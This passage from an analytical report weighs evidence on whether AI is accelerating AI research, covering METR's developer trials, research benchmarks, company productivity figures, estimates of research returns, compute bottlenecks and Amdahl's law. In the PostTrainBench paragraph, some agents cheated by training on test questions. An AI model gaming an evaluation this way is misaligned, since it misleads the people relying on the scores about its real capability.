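This result surprised people because earlier experiments had found large gains. In one, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI, but the task was artificial and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at real companies, in which those given an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. A count like this can rise without any more work getting done, for example if people split one job into two. Becker and colleagues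 avoided this problem by defining each task before the coin flip.

The results may also differ because the programmers had different levels of experience. In the three company trials, less experienced developers gained the most. METR's volunteers were experts on projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, so they had less to learn from an assistant. But only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

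METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published the results, which cover more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table converts the change in time into uplift.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
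| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so taken at face value the data are consistent with AI making no difference. But METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

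A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if programmers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the programmer withholds the tenth task, the trial measures no saving.

METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Selection affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended ones. The 2025 slowdown may therefore have been smaller than 19% across all the programmers'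 work, though selection can't explain why they misjudged the tasks they did submit.

One way around the problem is to give everyone the same task but different AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), an unpolished research note of 30 November, describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

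This is the gain from one model to a later one, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working alone. But it is close to what Good's argument depends on, because a better machine made people faster at a job that makes AI cheaper to train. Like AlphaEvolve's tasks, the job was unusually well suited to AI, because a program can score each attempt by timing it.

### Tests on research tasks

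Other tests measure how well AI does research tasks without human help. They can show whether a model is able to do a task, but not how much time it saves a company that has to choose the task, explain it and check the result.

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early direct comparison of AI agents with human experts. It had seven open-ended engineering tasks from AI research, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents quickly found the obvious improvements and then got stuck, while people kept making progress. The scores are out of date because they come from 2024 models, but the comparison explains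 why task length became the usual measure of what agents can do.

METR quantifies that idea with its time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Task length here means the time a person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

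The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon at a 50% success rate was 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest of any model as of late 2025. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised cares more about the horizon at 80%, or at an even higher success rate.

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model solves nearly all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and a handful of results. METR therefore gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and called any measurement above that level unreliable.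 Two models above 16 hours may differ greatly in ways these tasks can't measure. Even the estimate for Opus 4.5 was uncertain, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to noise.

PostTrainBench, published in March 2026, tests whether an AI agent can carry out one whole stage of AI development. The agent receives a raw language model, one graphics processor and ten hours to train the model to do well on a given benchmark. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers released. The developers had far more time and computing power, so the gap exaggerates the agents' lack of skill. On one benchmark, an agent trained a small Google model to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions.

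Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have produced better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, weak-to-strong training. In this problem, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who may one day have to supervise machines more capable than they are. Each method is scored by how close it brings the stronger model to the performance it would reach with correct supervision. Chan and colleagues also report that some systems predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. This is more surprising, because people often cite judgement about ideas as the part of research that machines lack. But the result holds only in some situations, and predicting which of several given ideas will work is easier than coming up with a good one.

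A research paper is harder to score. In *Nature* in 2026, Chris Lu and colleagues described their AI Scientist, a system built at Sakana AI that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results. The company had submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as agreed. People had picked the three papers from a larger number, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does. Chan and colleagues call the work an early proof of concept.

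A stricter test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, and authors may be hard on answers that differ from their own. Still, competent engineering combined with unconvincing research fits the evidence from mathematics, where models produced valid proofs that specialists found unreadable.

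Epoch AI has reached similar conclusions with newer models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. High scores on tests with clear answers evidently don't guarantee acceptable work on ordinary office tasks.

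### What workers report

Surveys cover far more people and kinds of work than any trial, but they depend on people's estimates of how they would have managed without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the median worker reported a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the true gain was that large.

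The survey asked about value because time saved can overstate how much AI helps. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of some data in ten minutes. Building it by hand might have taken two days, but without AI the researcher would probably have made a simple graph instead. The gain in value is therefore only how much more useful the display is than the graph, even though AI made the display much faster to build.

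METR (2026) analyzed records of sessions that seven of its own technical staff had with Claude Code, a programming agent, in January 2026. It estimated that AI made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks for which they used it, with higher figures for people who ran more agents at once. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the true speedup, partly because they leave out tasks for which the staff didn't use AI.

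The same caution applies to a study of OpenAI's engineers. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and asked language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 2% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025 produced changes that would have taken more than 24 hours. A year later the share was 8%. If the estimates are roughly right, no engineer could have done that much in a day without AI, so AI must have contributed a great deal. But without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else, and a change that takes longer to make isn't necessarily more valuable.

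### The companies' own figures

AI companies can see the research itself, and they publish a few figures about it. The most quoted is the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI writes. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that share rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The measure excludes discarded code, but it counts a line of routine test code as much as a line that makes training cheaper.

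Anthropic's other figure measures research more directly. The company classifies pieces of AI research and development by how much people contributed, and calculates the share that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings. A model may overrate the contribution of models like itself, so the increase is more trustworthy than the level, provided the ratings followed the same standard throughout. The share is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a company will naturally hand over the most routine quarter of its work first.

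OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed still needed some human intervention. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

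Outsiders have not always accepted the companies' conclusions from such data. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

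### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Evidence from ordinary software firms suggests that having AI write four-fifths of a company's code would not make the company several times as fast. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who analysed work records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After a company introduced AI agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code on average and submitted 23% more changes for approval. Neither the rate at which they completed planned tasks and major features nor the size of those tasks changed significantly.

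Review delayed much of the extra output. The average time between submitting a change and adding it to the product rose by 49%. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and companies had 14% more of their staff reviewing code. By March 2026, four in five of the companies used AI to help with reviews too, but people still wrote more than three-quarters of the comments.

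Poor code can also slow down later work. Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. Development sped up considerably in the projects that adopted it, but only for a short time. Their code also became more complicated and stayed that way, which the researchers found was a major reason the projects slowed down again.

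Neither study covers an AI company, where a few good experiments can matter more than a hundred product features. Thomas Kwa, writing in a personal capacity about Anthropic's rising code output, explains how the gap can arise even when the code is good. When code is easier to produce, people can test more ideas, but the share of good ideas stays about the same. They used to test only the most promising ones and now test many others as well, so most of the additional code goes into ideas of little value.

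The discussion of Kwa's post gives the example of a researcher who spends half the week writing code and half on other work, and needs both in fixed proportion. If AI writes the code instantly, she has twice as much time for the other work, so she completes at most twice as many projects and produces at most twice as much code. If her code output rises eightfold, she must be using code for different things. A large rise in code is therefore a sign that people have switched to uses that take less effort and are probably less valuable, so uplift must be smaller than the rise in code. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

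### Is AI itself improving faster?

The pace of AI progress would be better evidence, since it reflects only work that improves the models. Until autumn 2026, this evidence mostly favoured the sceptics. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam reported in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that he had not found the promised acceleration. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic reported the same month that it had seen no sustained doubling of its own pace.

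From 12 August to 29 October, METR had unusual access to Anthropic. It examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

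METR compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025 using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models explain part of the difference between this result and Naam's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably see an unchanged pace apart from a single jump when the Mythos models appeared. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

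The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which could have inflated the estimate substantially. If the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9, but if the normal earlier rate were 13 points, the ratio would be only about 1.5. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at other tasks.

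A faster pace is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR is confident that Anthropic had not simply started to increase its training computation faster. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. People remain in charge of the research, and AI mostly assists them, though METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

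Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, since they thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%. If Anthropic's employees overestimated by the same factor, AI would still have made them about 8 times as productive, but nobody knows whether people misjudge large gains by the same factor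 as small ones.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the cuts included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

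METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is moving fast. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR disagreed with the company's public risk report of August, finding that it had understated the acceleration. The result also surprised experts. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

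The size of the acceleration matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, the threshold requires actual or expected progress, as judged by Anthropic, to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

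She also argues that the staff's twelvefold estimate may be more plausible than it looks. AI progress depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as on researchers' work, so by her rough calculation AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall pace.

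## Diminishing returns and the need for computing power

A company whose researchers use AI can speed up, as Anthropic seems to have done, without starting a process that keeps accelerating on its own. Whether such a process would start once machines did all the research depends mainly on whether *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Most central estimates for AI are a little above 1, but they leave out a likely obstacle, the limited computing power for testing new ideas. Accounting for this limit may lower the estimates to well below 1.

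### How to measure returns

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so *r* is 1.5. This shortcut assumes that efficiency has been growing at a steady rate because the extra effort has exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

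In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s.

For chips, the figures imply that *r* was above 1. Over about forty years, density doubled some twenty times while effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort produced nearly five doublings of density, giving an *r* of nearly 5. A fixed team would still have slowed down. There was no explosion because denser chips contributed very little to the research on their successors. Chan and colleagues add that Bloom's group measured effort in money, which also pays for equipment, so *r* for labour alone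 would be lower.

### Estimates for AI

Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) used chess programs to make an early estimate of *r* for software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compared how fast efficiency has doubled in several areas with how fast the research behind it has grown. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a separate estimate from computer vision, the analysis of images, for a simulation Forethought published the same year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covered three branches of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives the most recent estimate and compares most of the earlier ones.

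| Estimate | Basis | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
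| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Almost every range includes 1. The first source of uncertainty is the measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in each field, which misses ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the effort they counted, as it probably did in universities, the true *r* is higher than their estimate.

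Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes *r* just under 1. Another measure of effort gives 1.89 for language models, about twice as high.

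The growth of efficiency is just as uncertain. Tadepalli argues that the relevant figure is how quickly the computing power needed to run AI falls, not the computing power needed to train it. His main source infers this from the prices of openly available models. It estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, after subtracting the effect of better hardware. He pools this with three estimates based on training, the lowest of which is a gain of only 9% a year, and arrives at about 2.5-fold. He compares this with the number of staff at leading companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, to get the *r* of 1.07.

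Tadepalli's simulations also account for how many research tasks AI can do. In them, learning the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. The most useful disclosure would therefore be how much computing power each company's successive models need to reach the same score. Since 2024, outsiders have had little reliable information even on training compute.

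### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to extrapolate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that λ and β stay constant, and that neither computing power nor data holds the research back.

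Ho and Whitfill drop that last assumption in their appendix. If experimental compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, AI can increase only the remaining third. In a simple model where extra labour can partly replace experiments, this reduces every estimate of *r* to a third of its original value. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the others are lower still. With Chan and colleagues' λ and β, each doubling would then take about 1.46 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.76 times. Nine doublings would take more than 23 years instead of 17 months.

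But research could still speed up a great deal before the acceleration faded. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce, per day. At about 500,000 tokens per researcher per day, that equals the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort tenfold. The extrapolation starts from today's pace and leaves out this jump.

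Jones's equation would probably exaggerate the jump, because it puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not achieve infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### The threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate how much each point would have to help researchers:

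1. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1 and a doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of effort.
2. They treat a doubling of efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of training compute, which has historically added about 4.5 points to the index.
3. To keep the loop going without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which takes a rise of about 15% per point.

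Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. Studies had not then established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

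The 9% figure is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Faster staff also raise total research effort by less than their own speed-up, because research needs experiments as well as labour. If the true gain was twofold, the 9% would fall to about 4% per point.

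However, the gain per point is probably rising, so the latest models may add more than the average. This autumn Anthropic's staff reported being about twice as productive as they had reported a few months earlier. If the productivity of the company's research as a whole had also doubled, and the models had gained fewer than 4.5 points in the meantime, the loop would have passed the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year and use threefold. The table shows what the other estimates would imply if research effort still tripled every year. The percentages are continuously compounded. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training.

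| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | *r* | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pre-training, the figure they use | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% gain would be enough. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, the threshold rises. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though probably from a very low level. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to show whether the companies are above or below the threshold.

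Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Nobody outside the companies has figures for how much they spend on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomised trial of how much an increase in capability raises research output. METR took a small step in that direction by comparing two Claude models on one fine-tuning task.

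They also report a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly, with each 1% improvement costing an estimated $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run, and they show the effect of spending more on the same model. In Good's loop the model itself gets better, so each version might find improvements that its predecessor missed.

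### Computing power for experiments

In their correction, Ho and Whitfill assumed that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. It may do so much better than that, or hardly at all. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out by looking at how companies had responded to prices.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another. If staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, and the company responds by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2. The consequences for an explosion depend on whether σ is above or below 1:

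- If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for scarce experiments, for instance by choosing and designing them better. An explosion then requires only that *r* be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, fixed experimental compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Explosive growth would require ideas to become easier to find as efficiency rose, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

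The ceiling on the speed of software progress can be high. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with σ at about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That would be an intelligence explosion in the loose sense, though not explosive growth in the mathematical sense.

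Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year, 27 in all. Their first model uses the total computing power spent on research and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing power. Their second model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of the largest training runs. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

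The two models give different explanations for the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. In the first model, they were replacing labour with something cheaper. But training runs also grew enormously, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive, even relative to wages. In the second model, companies spent a growing share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with labour.

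Better statistical methods won't settle this with the same data, because prices fell and training runs grew at the same time. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also means that prices can explain little once training compute is included in the model. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs.

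The first model has problems too. If it were correct, accounting for training compute should not change its estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the first model's estimate was 0.89 instead of 2.58. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, although these two estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold.

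The disagreement is partly about whether better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Forethought argues that they have done so in the past, and that training runs and experiments could therefore keep getting faster. This argument holds if researchers can test ideas on models of a fixed level of capability, since doubling efficiency would let them run twice as many tests. But if a useful experiment always needs a tenth of the computing power of the latest training run, a company with fixed hardware can never run more of them, however good its algorithms become.

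Researchers already use small experiments to predict what will work in large ones. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, such a gain speeds up progress once but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

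A company could settle the matter most directly by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents to reduce the cost. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still. The managers' answers would be guesses, but better informed than those of outsiders.

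Companies will keep adding computing power. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue from better AI can pay for more chips. This creates a second feedback loop, which could supply the computing power that the first needs for experiments. The second loop is slower because it requires making chips and building data centres.

### Improvements that work only at scale

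Most estimates of *r* assume that a better algorithm raises efficiency by the same factor in training runs of any size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. They extrapolated the results to the largest runs and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all the others together contributed a factor of about 2.6.

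The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one of the changes that depend on scale. It saves a lot of computing power in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms was therefore possible only because companies were also buying more computing power. With fixed hardware, *r* would be lower than the historical figures suggest. The 9% a year in Tadepalli's average comes from the factor of 2.6, which on its own would put *r* at about 0.1.

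Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute times algorithm quality, but quality counts only until it equals training compute. Suppose training compute is 100. As quality rises from 50 to 100, capability rises from 5,000 to 10,000. Further improvement in the algorithms adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

But they also suggest that companies found algorithms of this kind because that is what they were looking for. A company that expects to train a much larger model next year has little reason to search for methods that get more out of a small one. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers could search for those methods, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent.

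Researchers could test how much the computing power saved by new algorithms depends on scale by training models of several sizes with old and new algorithms and comparing the savings. Past data can't show how many improvements companies would find if they concentrated on small training runs, so companies would have to try it. Tests at the largest scale need as much computing power as a leading company's training run, so almost no one else could do them.

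### Running short of training data

AI progress has relied heavily on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies also pay experts to write examples for models to learn from, but people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them.

In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got around the shortage of data by having models learn from their own checked attempts, as AlphaProof did with Lean. Much of AI research also suits this approach, since an agent can measure whether a change makes a model learn faster. In biology, finding the answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data could therefore hold back the broad capabilities that matter across the economy while the narrow capabilities that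 help improve AI algorithms continue to advance.

Researchers disagree about how much of past progress came from data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of web pages and heavy spending on examples for the later stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering is probably a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce more examples for the later stages. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most new algorithms have the same effect as adding data, in which case a data shortage is less likely to stop progress.

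Ho and Whitfill would become less confident in a software-driven explosion if most improvements turned out to come from better data. They propose controlled experiments, because earlier researchers analysed published results and could not choose which algorithms were paired with which data. A researcher could, for instance, train an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data, and see which improves more on the old algorithm trained on old data. Companies could also publish what they spend on data, since hardly any estimates exist.

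## What happens when machines speed up only part of the research

A narrow program can speed up its own improvement, but further gains help less as its part of the work gets faster and cheaper. Once that part takes almost no time or money, the rest of the work limits how fast research can go. Whether progress then stalls depends on how soon machines can take over the other parts too.

### Amdahl's law

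In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. The argument applies to any job with several necessary parts. Suppose a job takes one day, and a machine can speed up a fraction *p* of it by a factor of *s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p* days, and the machine's part now takes *p*/*s* days. The whole job becomes faster by a factor of

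1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, *p*/*s* cannot fall below zero, so the overall gain can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of the work the machine speeds up | Overall gain if that part is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Research only doubles in pace if machines do half of it instantly, but it speeds up about ninefold if they do 99% of it ten times as fast. The last few per cent matter most, because raising the machines' share from 90% to 99% raises the maximum possible speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

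Amdahl's law gives a rough check on the companies' figures. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If that work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the company's research and development would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was a factor of two. If both figures are about right, much of the speed-up must come from AI helping with work that people still lead. The comparison is loose because Anthropic counted pieces of work rather than hours.

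Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A company that can write code almost instantly might replace some of its slow work with extra code, for example by simulating a device instead of building it. The overall speedup can then be larger than the formula predicts. But if no part of the work can be skipped or replaced, the limit holds.

### The most a perfect kernel could save

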